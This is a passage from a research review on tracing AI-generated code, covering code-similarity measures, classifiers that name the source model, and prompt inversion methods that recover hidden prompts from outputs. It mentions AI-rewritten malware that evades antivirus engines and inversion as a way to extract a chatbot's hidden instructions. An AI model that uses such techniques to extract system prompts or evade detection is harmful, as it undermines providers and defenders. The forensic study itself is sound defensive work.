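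The style of the prompt had little effect on how similar the programs were. Although one style asked for unconventional solutions, two programs from the same style were only 0.02 to 0.03 more similar than two from different styles. An analyst who compares solutions to one problem therefore has fair evidence about which model wrote them but almost none about the prompt. Programs from two strangers who gave the same model the same task could easily look related. However, strangers would also word the task differently, and Nogueira and colleagues kept the problem statements the same.

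Their results also bear on shared mistakes, which look like strong evidence of a common origin. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ out of *T* tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

expected shared failures = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

If one program fails five of ten tests and another fails four, they would share two failures on average by chance. Nogueira and colleagues measure how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above that average, so if all four of the second program's failures are shared, the score is about 2.4. The mean score over all pairs of programs was 2.04, and it rose to 3.39 on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed size. Programs by the same model shared more failures, but programs by different models also shared many more than expected by chance. Two programs may therefore fail on the same unusual input only because the problem is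 difficult.

### How many algorithms one model uses

Programs can use the same method even when their token sequences and syntax trees differ. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured variety in the method itself. They asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with solutions by human contestants.

Their measure, the *Vendi score*, estimates how many distinct solutions a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of solutions, takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the similarity is concentrated in groups, scales them to add up to 1, and computes

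score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For 50 solutions, the score is 1 if they are all identical and 50 if no two have anything in common. If they fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and entirely different between them, the two nonzero eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. To measure similarity, Jangra and Muresan trained an embedding model on larger language models' judgements of whether two programs use different algorithms.

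Human solutions scored 14.27, while the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, although the models had twice as many attempts as there were human solutions to a typical problem. As a rough illustration, suppose a model chooses among five equally common approaches. Two unconnected people who ask it for the same program would get the same approach one time in five, so a match in approach would have a likelihood ratio of at most 5. If some approaches are more common than others, the ratio for the popular ones is lower. The models in the test tended to favour approaches that were more popular among humans, with a correlation of 0.70.

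Using several models adds surprisingly little algorithmic variety. A pool of solutions from all 24 models scored only 6.69, so different models tend to choose the same algorithms. A shared algorithm is therefore weak evidence even that two programs came from the same model.

Variety increased more when Jangra and Muresan asked Gemma-4-31B for a solution unlike those it had already given. On the 412 problems with enough correct solutions from both the model and humans, the model reached 70.5% of the human score with 25 solutions each. This agrees with the experiment by Hortea and colleagues, in which the model also had information about earlier versions. The twelve models that Nogueira and colleagues tested had no such information, which may be why a general request for unconventional code changed so little.

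Training also affects how often a model repeats itself. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for correct code often repeat implementations, as measured with the plagiarism detector JPlag. Penalizing repetition during training generally made the successful programs more varied. Because models differ in how much they repeat themselves, a false-match rate has to be measured again for each new model.

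People who use a model as an assistant may also end up with similar programs. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers working with and without a language model. On algorithmic tasks, those with a model explored a narrower range of solutions because its suggestions converged on a few standard algorithms. On open-ended design tasks, their solutions were as varied as those of programmers without one. Code that searches through folders is probably closer to the algorithmic tasks, so strangers' versions of it would match more often than their versions of a complete program with many design choices.

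### Programs without a fixed design

Hortea and colleagues caution that their signatures depend on the division of the program into parts, and they did not test an undivided program. Work on harmless code gives some idea of what happens when a prompt specifies less about the program.

Programs generated from the same prompt can have almost no vocabulary in common, and the benchmark *DevBench* (2026) is an extreme case. Its developers used 36 prompts, one for each combination of language and type of task, and generated many test items from each. They then compared items from the same prompt by their tokens, giving less weight to common ones. The mean similarity was 0.094 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of tokens. It was lowest for Python, at 0.060, and highest for C++, at 0.116, because C++ programs need more standard opening lines. The items were meant to be different exercises, so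 each prompt specified a type of task rather than a particular program. The similarity between programs from one prompt seems to depend on how much of the code the prompt dictates.

A prompt may also leave a trace in the choice of algorithm. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) ran 46,535 tests on 11 tasks, adding details to the prompt without changing the task. Some details were irrelevant to the task, such as a team name, a project codename or a colour theme. In 48% of the combinations of model, task and type of irrelevant detail, changing the detail changed at least one algorithm's share by more than 15 percentage points. In at least half of the combinations, it changed no algorithm's share.

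This trace is too weak to use on a single program. On a task that can be solved by computing Fibonacci numbers in several ways, the models chose a memory-saving method 35% of the time when the prompt had no added detail and 68% to 84% of the time when it had one. Finding that method in a program makes it at most 2.4 times as likely that the prompt contained such a detail. A large batch of programs from one prompt could give a clearer signal, but the analyst would first have to know that they came from one prompt, which is what the comparison was meant to show.

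Even identical requests can lead to different algorithms. Narula and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero and usually sent each prompt five times. In 16.5% of 5,674 cases, the answers included more than one type of algorithm. Their automatic classifier agreed with a check of 100 samples only 87% of the time, so some of this variation may be classification error.

### Variants made by rewriting earlier ones

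An attacker who already has a program can also have a model rewrite it. *LLMalMorph* (2025) describes 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples. A person had to repair code that did not compile. For several of the more complex samples, the share of antivirus engines that detected the variants was typically 10% to 15% lower than for the original. The researchers did not test whether the variants could still be linked to the original.

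Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested whether repeated rewriting carries a program further from its starting point with every step. They used harmless programs in a small made-up language for steering a character around a grid. At each of the 300 steps in a chain, a model received the current program and returned a changed one, which did not have to behave the same way. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures, meaning the control flow that remains after placeholders replace the specific actions, directions and conditions.

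Most chains kept returning to the same few forms. The researchers ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct structures, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs. A simple non-AI method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 distinct structures per chain.

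This might help defenders, since collecting the early variants of a chain could already give them the structures of many later ones. But the result varied greatly with the wording and the model. Over 30 repetitions each, one wording produced an average of 1.7 structures and another 140, and similar wordings could give very different results. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per wording, and a full programming language offers many more ways to write the same thing.

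If rewrites keep returning to familiar forms, that could also mislead a defender. The published counts cover only the distinct forms within each chain, so they don't show whether chains from different starting programs reach the same forms. If they do, two unrelated families would grow more alike with each rewrite, and a clustering method would eventually merge them.

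## Classifiers that name the model behind a piece of code

Nogueira and colleagues found that one model's solutions to a problem resemble each other more than they resemble another model's. A classifier that learned each model's patterns could therefore identify the model behind a program, which would establish whether code variants share a generator.

### From programmers' habits to models' habits

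*Code stylometry*, which researchers first applied to human programmers, identifies a program's author from measurable habits, such as the average length of names, the share of lines that are comments, the placement of brackets, or how often one kind of node appears beneath another in the syntax tree. A researcher collects programs by known authors, turns each program into a list of these measurements, and trains a classifier to match lists to authors.

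*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results for human programmers, which look strong. In 2015, Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reached 92% accuracy on 1,600 contestants in Google's programming contest, and by 2021 another group had reached 92.3% on 8,903 programmers. Code from outside such collections is harder to attribute. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier that scored 98% on curated programs and much less on realistic ones.

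A researcher can generate thousands of code samples from a language model, whereas most programmers leave few. But models learn from largely the same public code and can write in many styles, so a model may not have a style of its own.

Models show consistent habits in how they write code. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 2,869 programming problems. ChatGPT's programs had the highest median number of lines and Qwen's the lowest. Claude tended to use long, descriptive names. DeepSeek and Qwen often joined the words of a name with underscores, against the usual convention in Java.

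Closely related models can write the same program differently. When Bisztray and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for a C program that prints one sentence, GPT-4o added comments to two lines and GPT-4.1 added none. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the last stages of training, when developers adjust a model with selected examples and human feedback, because the two models probably learned from similar code before that.

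### Picking the model from a fixed list

Most studies test closed-set attribution, in which the true source is always one of the classifier's candidates. For their benchmark LLM-AuthorBench, Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting a given number of integers in C, and filled in the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each solved every task, giving 32,000 programs, all checked to compile.

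Their best classifier starts from CodeT5+, a code model with one part that reads code and another that writes it. They replaced the writing part with a small classifier. Given programs by five models from different companies, it named the right model 95.40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.56% of the time. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on simple measurements of the code in less than a minute and reached 90.8% on the five models.

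The design of the test may have helped the classifier. Each template produced about 13 tasks that differ only in details such as the size of the list, and Bisztray and colleagues do not report keeping the training templates out of the test set. If the two sets shared templates, the classifier would have seen the same model solve nearly the same tasks in training. The classifier also recognised code written for new tasks from new templates, but the researchers checked this only for the two OpenAI models.

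Tihanyi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, built a larger collection called LLM-NodeJS, which has 50,000 JavaScript programs for web servers. Twenty models wrote the programs by solving each of 250 tasks ten times. BERT, a general-purpose text model that the researchers trained for the task, identified the source among five models from different families 97.9% of the time. With five OpenAI models, it was right 90.2% of the time, and a classifier built on CodeT5 reached 95.76%.

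Tihanyi and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.5% for the CodeT5 classifier across all 20 models in the text of their study, but 85.95% in the results table. The two figures probably come from different training runs. They mention that storing numbers less precisely cut training from 958 minutes to 111 and lowered accuracy by one to three points, and the table lists the shorter time. Both accuracies are far above the 5% expected from guessing.

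These 20-model scores may also be inflated because each model solved every task ten times, and the same tasks appear in both training and testing. The effect seems small, since a CodeBERT classifier for five models scored only one or two points lower on 500 new programs written for unseen tasks and obtained directly from OpenAI.

### Subtracting the task from the code

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by reserving 228 of their 2,869 tasks for testing. They also designed their classifier, DCAN, to remove the influence of the task on the embedding, because two models that solve the same task write similar code, which can hide the differences between them.

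DCAN treats the embedding of a program as a sum of two parts, one that depends on the task and one that depends on the model. UniXcoder first produces the full embedding *h*_base. A small neural network estimates the task part *h*_com from it. Subtraction leaves the part that should identify the model:

*h*_spec = *h*_base − *h*_com

A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows why it helps to remove the task's contribution. Suppose that task A contributes (5, 0) and task B contributes (0, 5), while model X adds (1, −1) and model Y adds (−1, 1). The embeddings are then (6, −1) for X's solution to A, (4, 1) for Y's solution to A and (1, 4) for X's solution to B. X's solution to A is closer to Y's solution to A than to X's own solution to B. Subtracting the task parts leaves (1, −1) for both of X's solutions and (−1, 1) for Y's.

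Real embeddings do not come with labels for the two parts, so DCAN has to learn the split from two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The classification loss *L*_cls is high when *h*_spec leads the classifier to the wrong model. The consistency loss *L*_rc is the average cosine distance between the task parts of programs that solve the same task, so it is high when those parts differ. Training minimises

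*L*_total = *L*_cls + 0.2 × *L*_rc

Averaged over C, Go, Java and Python, DCAN reached an F1 of 92.94% on programs without comments and 98.38% on programs with comments. The subtraction contributed little. On the 912 Java test programs without comments, a classifier that used the full embedding had an accuracy of 92.65%, and one that used *h*_spec had an accuracy of 93.17%, a gain of about five programs.

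This may be because the consistency loss also falls to zero when the task part is the same for every program, in which case subtracting it removes no information about the task. Guo and colleagues found that the task part alone identified the model no better than chance, as they intended, but a constant task part would give the same result.

### What the classifiers pick up

A large share of the signal comes from comments. The table compares scores before and after changes to the code, using F1 for DCAN and accuracy for the others.

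| Test | Change to the code | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AuthorBench, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o (BERT) | no comments | 94.75 | 91.62 |
| LLM-AuthorBench, five models (BERT) | no comments | 92.65 | 85.45 |
| DCAN, four models, four languages | no comments | 98.38 | 92.94 |
| DCAN, four models, Python absent from training | no comments | 93.48 | 69.70 |
| LLM-NodeJS, five OpenAI models (CodeT5) | names shortened | 95.76 | 90.02 |
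| LLM-NodeJS, 20 models (CodeT5) | names shortened | 85.95 | 83.61 |
| LLM-NodeJS, 20 models (CodeT5) | disguised, then partly restored | 85.95 | 79.94 |

When identifying which of five models had written a program, BERT made twice as many mistakes if the code had no comments. DCAN made more than four times as many without comments, but Guo and colleagues compared separate sets of programs, because they had asked the models either to write comments or to leave them out. Comments matter most when the programming language is new to the classifier, probably because a model explains its code in similar English whatever programming language it uses.

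Shortening the names in the code lowers the classifiers' accuracy less than one might expect. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers rely on the deeper structure of programs. They also measured the similarity between programs with three parts of CodeBLEU. Average data-flow similarity was 0.40 for programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models. The corresponding averages were 0.59 and 0.43 for syntax trees, and 0.25 and 0.04 for token sequences.

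The evidence that classifiers rely on code structure is less clear than it looks. A tool that shortens variable names normally leaves text strings and the names of library functions alone, so a classifier could still recognise a model by the wording of its error messages. Bisztray and colleagues found that structural measurements, such as counts of syntax-tree nodes, changed the accuracy of their simpler classifiers by no more than about 0.4 points, while the presence of comments changed it by two to three points.

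The scores also depend on the classifier having been trained on the same kind of altered code. The results table for LLM-NodeJS lists a training time for each form of the code, which suggests a separate classifier for each. An analyst would first have to work out how a sample had been altered. Tihanyi and colleagues say that fully obfuscating the code, for example by encoding strings and scrambling control flow, lowers accuracy because it makes programs much longer, but they give no score for it.

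Short, simple programs are the hardest to attribute. DCAN's F1 was 85% for easy problems in mathematics and logic and 90% for hard ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that easy problems have standard solutions, which all models write in nearly the same way.

### Asking a language model who wrote the code

Instead of training a classifier, an investigator could ask a language model whether it wrote a given program. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested this in *Style, Not Self* by showing five commercial models their own and each other's solutions to sets of Python problems, one program at a time. They scored the answers by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of a model's own programs that got a "yes" and the share of other models' programs that got a "no". A model that always answers "no" scores 50% on this measure, although it would have been right about two thirds of the time in this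 test.

Across all five models and three problem sets, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. In a second test, each model had to pick its own program from a pair. GPT-5 did so 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but this may reflect program length rather than self-recognition, since always picking the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose programs were short, picked the other model's program about 70% of the time. Over 14 pairings, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one.

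Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the programs, renamed local variables and standardised the layout. Ten of the 12 tests they repeated gave results between 44% and 58%, which they could not distinguish from chance. The other two results reflected a remaining difference in length. A simple trained classifier that counts short runs of characters still separated most of the pairs. The altered code therefore contains traces of the model that wrote it, but a language model does not find them without training.

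An early version of their experiment was flawed because the prompt listed the candidate authors in the same order as the programs, which let most models score between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

### Models that are missing from the training data

In an investigation, the true source may be a model that the classifier has never seen. The closest large test of this situation is *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which has two million code samples in nine programming languages. The samples come from people and from 77 models, grouped into 11 families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemini. A classifier has to label each sample "human" or name the model's family, and it is scored by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

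The best classifier, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.328, compared with 0.237 for CodeBERT and 0.057 for random guessing. CodeT5+, whose encoder did best on LLM-AuthorBench, scored 0.054, the same as always predicting the most common label.

Models that were missing from the training data were harder still to identify. Averaged over all the classifiers, macro-F1 was 0.149 on models from the training data and 0.046 on new ones. The average includes several simple classifiers that failed almost completely on new models, and ModernBERT did better than the rest on both groups. But all the new models belonged to families in the training data, so the correct family was always among the possible answers, which would not be true for a model from a new family.

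The new models explain only part of the gap between these scores and the 95% in the closed tests, because the score for familiar models is also low. AICD Bench covers more languages, more kinds of program and many more models than those tests, and human code greatly outnumbers the code of any one family. Orel and colleagues also gave every classifier the same short training and did not try to maximize each one's score.

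ModernBERT correctly labelled 81% of the programs from the OpenAI family, but it also labelled an average of about 12% of programs from the other ten families as "OpenAI". The likelihood ratio of that label is therefore about 7. If all 11 families were equally common in a collection of AI-written code, only about 41% of the programs labelled "OpenAI" would come from that family.

ModernBERT did worse on other families. It correctly attributed 7% of DeepSeek's programs and spread the rest over StarCoder, Llama, OpenAI and others. It labelled nearly half of StarCoder's programs as human and assigned more than half of Gemini's to Gemma, another Google family.

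One remedy is to let the classifier return "unknown". *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, describes methods that do this and so avoid confident wrong answers, but they focus on the known generators and do little to improve results on new ones. Bisztray et al. and Tihanyi et al. both leave unlisted models to future work.

Another approach tests for one particular model instead of choosing from a list. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents Anubis, a tool that tests whether a batch of programs came from a given model by comparing the batch with the probabilities that the model assigns to code. With about 2,000 samples, it distinguished models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma with an AUC of at least 0.9. A provider could run such a test on its own model, but few investigators will have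 2,000 programs that they know came from the same source.

### How 88.4% accuracy can mean nothing

Task 13 of SemEval-2026, a yearly competition for language-processing systems, shows how misleading a single score can be. In one part, 34 teams had to label code as human-written or as the work of one of ten model families. Of the 500,000 training samples, 442,000 were human-written, so a classifier that labeled every sample as human would be 88.4% accurate on them without identifying any model. The two smallest families had about 2,000 samples each.

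To show the effect of class imbalance, Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a CodeBERT classifier without correcting for it. The classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro-F1 of 0.086.

A program that always answers "human" would do equally well. Out of 1,000 samples it gets 884 right, so its accuracy is 88.4%. For the human class, its precision is 0.884 and its recall is 1, which gives

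F1 = 2 × 0.884 × 1 / (0.884 + 1) = 0.938

A classifier that labels all code as human-written never names any of the ten families, so its F1 score is 0 on each of them. Its F1 on human code is 0.938, so its macro-F1, the average over the 11 classes, is 0.938 / 11, or about 0.085. Chauhan and Nur put this score at 0.091 and conclude that their trained classifier did worse, but 0.091 is 1/11, which would require a perfect F1 on human code. The trained classifier's score is practically equal to 0.085, so it had learned almost nothing about the families.

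Chauhan and Nur then weighted mistakes on rare classes more heavily during training. On the validation data, macro-F1 rose to 0.345 and accuracy fell to 78.7%. Human code makes up 88.4% of the samples, so even if every correct answer was for human code, the classifier attributed at least 11% of the human-written programs to a language model.

Stronger entries did somewhat better on the official test, which again included new models from known families. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, combined several training runs of UniXcoder, gave it the beginning and end of long programs, and came seventh with 0.422. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came 13th with 0.396 using a version of Google's CodeGemma. The organisers' CodeBERT baseline scored 0.229. The top teams scored well above Skurla and colleagues, so higher scores are possible.

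The same sources are easy to identify across systems. Ispas and Nisioi found that human code and, going by the order of their list, OpenAI's code had F1 scores of at least 0.80. The class that corresponds to DeepSeek never scored above 0.11. DeepSeek was also among the hardest families for ModernBERT. Bisztray and colleagues' classifier confused DeepSeek with other models more often than it did any other model, but still identified 723 of its 800 programs correctly.

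### New versions and converging styles

OpenAI's code may have been easy to recognise partly because AICD Bench included only two OpenAI models, the closely related GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A classifier trained on their code may not recognise their successors. Tihanyi and colleagues measured a median data-flow similarity of 0.11 between programs by GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, but 0.31 between programs by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini.

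Studies of other kinds of output support the same conclusion. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked language models for one-word answers, such as the name of a colour or a dance, and measured how unusual each model's choices were. Asked eight times per category, one version of DeepSeek's V3 gave the same answer every time in 35 of 96 categories. The later V3.2 did so in seven, and its choices were among the most unusual in the study. The study attributes this difference to later stages of training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that models from the same company usually do not group together by prose style. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were in the same group at one temperature setting but in different groups at another, so a user's settings can also alter the style.

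Retraining a classifier for each new public model is affordable. All 32,000 programs in LLM-AuthorBench cost about $350 to generate, and accuracy hardly improved beyond about 2,000 programs per model. At that average price, 2,000 programs from a new model would cost about $22. Retraining does not help with a model that an attacker has privately modified, because the defender cannot generate samples from it.

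Models' coding styles might also grow more alike over time, which would make every classifier less accurate. Tihanyi and colleagues cite concerns that models increasingly train on text and code written by other models, and they expect the boundaries between styles to blur gradually. A model trained on another model's programs would plausibly pick up some of its stylistic traits, and a classifier might then confuse the two. None of the attribution studies here tested this directly. The closest evidence is ModernBERT's confusion of Gemini with Gemma, which Orel and colleagues attribute to shared design and training.

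Evidence that models are converging is weak so far. Across 58 models from six providers, *The One-Word Census* found a slight trend toward more conventional answers in later releases, with a correlation of −0.27. Among models of similar size, the correlation was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. One-word answers may also reveal little about code. Jangra and Muresan found that models already often choose the same algorithm.

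### Imitation, mixed authorship and compiled code

People can imitate the coding styles that classifiers learn to recognize. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which automatic edits misled two leading classifiers of human programmers, including that of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in 99% of attempts. Tihanyi and colleagues name deliberate imitation as a risk for classifiers that identify models too, but did not test it. A style match is therefore weaker evidence when somebody had a reason to fake it.

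AICD Bench includes one form of imitation, code from models that developers had prompted or trained to write like people. A separate test required classifiers to label code as human, AI, mixed or imitation. ModernBERT labelled 72% of the imitation code correctly, 19% as ordinary AI code and 7% as human. The best macro-F1 on this test was 0.617.

Mixed code, meaning human programs that a model has completed or rewritten, was harder to classify. ModernBERT labelled 58% of it as purely AI-written and only 39% as mixed. Much of the mixed code in the test came from a collection of human programs rewritten by Llama 3.3, which was absent from the training data. Such a program could reasonably be attributed to either the human or the model, but a classifier that gives one answer per program can name at most one of them. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work on prose in which rewriting a text with a language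 model made its original author harder to identify and left the style of the rewriting model. If the same is true of code, the classifier may name the model that last edited a program.

Compilation removes the comments that helped the classifiers most, but human style can partly survive it. In 2011, Nathan Rosenblum and colleagues showed that a programmer's habits remain detectable in the executable, and Caliskan and others later identified programmers from executables as well. According to Bisztray and colleagues, accuracy on executables is lower than on source code but far above chance.

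It is less clear how well this carries over to language models. The attribution studies described here all used source code. Their results on JavaScript with shortened names are encouraging, because shortening names removes some of the same information as compiling. But an optimising compiler also rearranges the remaining structure, and executables contain library code that the model did not write.

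### What the name of the model is worth

Suppose that a classifier worked perfectly and that every attacker used only one model. Two samples by the same attacker would then always come from the same model. If a quarter of attackers used a certain model, finding that it wrote both samples would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25, or 4, as would a matching DNA profile that a quarter of the population shares. In the earlier collection of a thousand files, this would improve the odds that a given pair belongs to one family from about 1:2,600 to about 1:650.

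A rare model would be much stronger evidence. If only one attacker in a hundred used it, the ratio would be 100, but only with a classifier that almost never makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of the rare model's programs and wrongly attributes 5% of all other programs to it, with independent errors. Most of the programs attributed to the rare model would then come from other models, and the ratio for two such attributions would fall from 100 to about 3. The same error rates would lower the common model's ratio from 4 to about 3.

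If a classifier names different models for two samples, that is only weak evidence that the samples have different operators, because one person can use several models. A batch of samples already linked by other means is more useful than a single sample, since the classifier's errors on individual programs partly cancel out. A batch also shows how much a model varies its output. When Gurkan and colleagues had seven models rewrite programs repeatedly, the ranking of the models by variety stayed largely the same across four prompts.

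The model's name is most useful as a lead, because it identifies the company an investigator should ask for records of the request. If millions of people use the model, the investigator has to rely on those records to find the user.

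## Tracing variants to a prompt: recovery from outputs and the provider's own records

An investigator without access to the provider's records can still try to reconstruct the prompt from the code, which researchers call *prompt inversion* or language model inversion. It would help most when the prompt is long and unusual, because few people use the same one.

Analysts can sometimes recover a prompt without inversion. HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Google's Gemini while running, sends a fixed prompt, so an analyst who reverse-engineers the program or monitors its traffic may be able to read the prompt directly. Inversion is for cases where a model wrote the code in advance and only the attacker and the provider have the prompt.

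### Guessing from a handful of outputs

*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) describes a method that uses a language model, GPT-3.5 in the paper's tests, to infer a prompt from about five of its outputs, without any training. Several outputs work better than one because the model that produced them adds details that weren't in the prompt. When the hidden prompt asked for start-up ideas, a guess based on one output wrongly included customer service and cybersecurity, which only that output had mentioned. A guess based on five outputs left such details out.

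The full method improves its guesses by trial and error. GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts, and the system runs each one and measures how many words the new answer shares with each original output. A candidate's score is

score = (mean overlap + highest overlap) / 2

If a candidate's answer overlaps with the five originals by 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, its score is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6. The highest overlap counts separately because a good candidate may happen to reproduce only one of the originals. GPT-3.5 then describes how the new answers differ from the originals and revises the candidates. After five rounds and 230 queries, the best candidate is the final guess.

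Li and Klabjan measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the guessed and true prompts. For the same kind of prompts, the average was 90.1% with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2% with another. Such scores can be high even for poor guesses. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), GPT-4's guesses at code prompts had an average cosine similarity of 80.3%, but their BLEU score, which measures shared runs of words on a scale of 0 to 100, was only 6.8. *Exact recovery*, a much stricter measure that counts only prompts recovered word for word, was zero.

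Li and Klabjan tested role-playing instructions, mathematics problems, factual questions, general instructions and creative writing, but had no dataset of code prompts. Their method did worst on prompts that restrict the form of the answer. In one case, the hidden prompt was an instruction to draw any object the user named, using only text characters. All five outputs were the same drawing of a cat, and the recovered prompt was just a request for that drawing. If a prompt requires code without explanation, its outputs could give the method similarly little to work with.

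Using this method on suspect files is also circular, because it needs five outputs known to come from one prompt, and the analyst is trying to find out whether the files share a prompt.

### Next-token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one token. The finished text shows only the tokens picked. The full list of probabilities contains much more information about the prompt, but it is long, with about 100,000 entries per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

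Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to shorten the list without losing information. The model computes all its probabilities from a much smaller set of numbers, its *hidden state* *h*. Each token *i* has a fixed list of weights *w*ᵢ, and its log-probability is *w*ᵢ · *h* minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token *r* cancels that term:

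log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵣ) · *h*

Each such difference gives a linear equation for the unknown numbers in *h*. If *h* has 4,600 numbers, an outside estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then 4,600 independent differences determine it. This compression let Nazir and colleagues use the probabilities from many steps. They trained a separate model on two million prompts to turn the compressed lists back into prompts.

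Two earlier methods also trained a model to guess prompts. *Language Model Inversion* used the probabilities from a single generation step, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used only the output text. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, also work from text, but their method needs the weights of the model that wrote it. The table gives results on prompts that ask for code. Token F1 measures how many words the guess and the true prompt share, in any order.

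| Method | Evidence used | Model that wrote the code | Exact recovery (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion* | probabilities, one step | Llama 2 Chat | 8.2 | 73.9 |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, retested by Nazir and colleagues | text | Llama 2 Chat | 16.9 | 80.3 |
| Nazir and colleagues | probabilities, 32 steps | Llama 2 Chat | 56.7 | 92.2 |
| Nazir and colleagues | probabilities, 32 steps | Llama 3 Instruct | 21.6 | 81.4 |
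| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, retested by Ye and colleagues | one text output | Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned | 2.1 | 58.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | one text output and model weights | Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned | 2.5 | 63.5 |

The last two rows use a different set of code prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Nazir and colleagues reached 60.5% on Llama 2 Chat with 64 steps. They suspect that Llama 3 is harder to invert because its developers trained it more thoroughly to follow instructions safely.

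A recovered prompt can be close to the original and still miss details an investigator needs. One hidden prompt in the test by Nazir and colleagues asked the model to edit a Python snippet, remove any errors and make it more readable. The recovered prompt asked for better readability but didn't mention Python or errors. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a database query was for names that start with "A". The recovered prompt asked for names that contain an "A", although it got the query's other conditions, on user number and age, right.

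These tests are also easier than a real investigation. Nazir and colleagues attribute part of their success to models repeating the prompt in their answers. In one example, the prompt asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, and Llama 2 Chat restated the task in English before writing any code. Investigators would not have that restatement if an attacker had copied only the code.

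Outsiders seldom have the probabilities either, because the finished file doesn't contain them and nobody can recompute them without the prompt. The provider could log them, but it already has the prompt and doesn't need to recover it. The method suits someone who can query a service while its hidden instructions are in force, for example to learn how a company has configured its chatbot.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured how much the probabilities help in recovering inputs. They searched for inputs of one to three random tokens to a small model whose weights they had. The search recovered 16.7% of the inputs exactly from 100 tokens of output text alone. Adding the probability data for only the top-ranked token at each step raised this to 69.0%, and the full probability lists raised it to 94.1%. A longer search on the same model recovered every three-token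 input but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs.

### A model that predicts the previous token

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, train a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given an answer, the model writes backwards until it has produced a prompt. This method doesn't need probabilities or model weights.

To train it, they had the target model write a 256-token text starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed the token order of each text. One round takes about 38 million tokens and an hour on a single graphics processor. They then adjusted the reversed model on 400 real prompts with the target's answers and tested it on 100 others. The prompts were 25 to 30 tokens long and came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

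On answers from a small Qwen model, the method had an "exact match" score of 64.77, compared with 0.64 for Li and Klabjan's method. The score can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, although Suhail and colleagues define it that way. Every prompt recovered word for word has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 must be at least as high as that share, and it was only 63.64. The score probably gives credit for partial matches, so it is not comparable with the exact recovery rates in the table.

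When the answers came from a Llama model, the score fell to 17, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. An analyst would therefore have to identify the model first, and the classifiers that do this make many mistakes outside closed tests. The probability-based method has the same weakness. Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its token F1 was 82.9% on code prompts to that model, but 48.0% on prompts to the 13-billion-parameter version.

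Suhail and colleagues did not test code separately, but one of their examples involves it. The original prompt was a request for an explanation of an effect in options trading and a simple trading strategy "with code". The recovered prompt included the effect and how to exploit it, but not the request for code.

### Many prompts, one program

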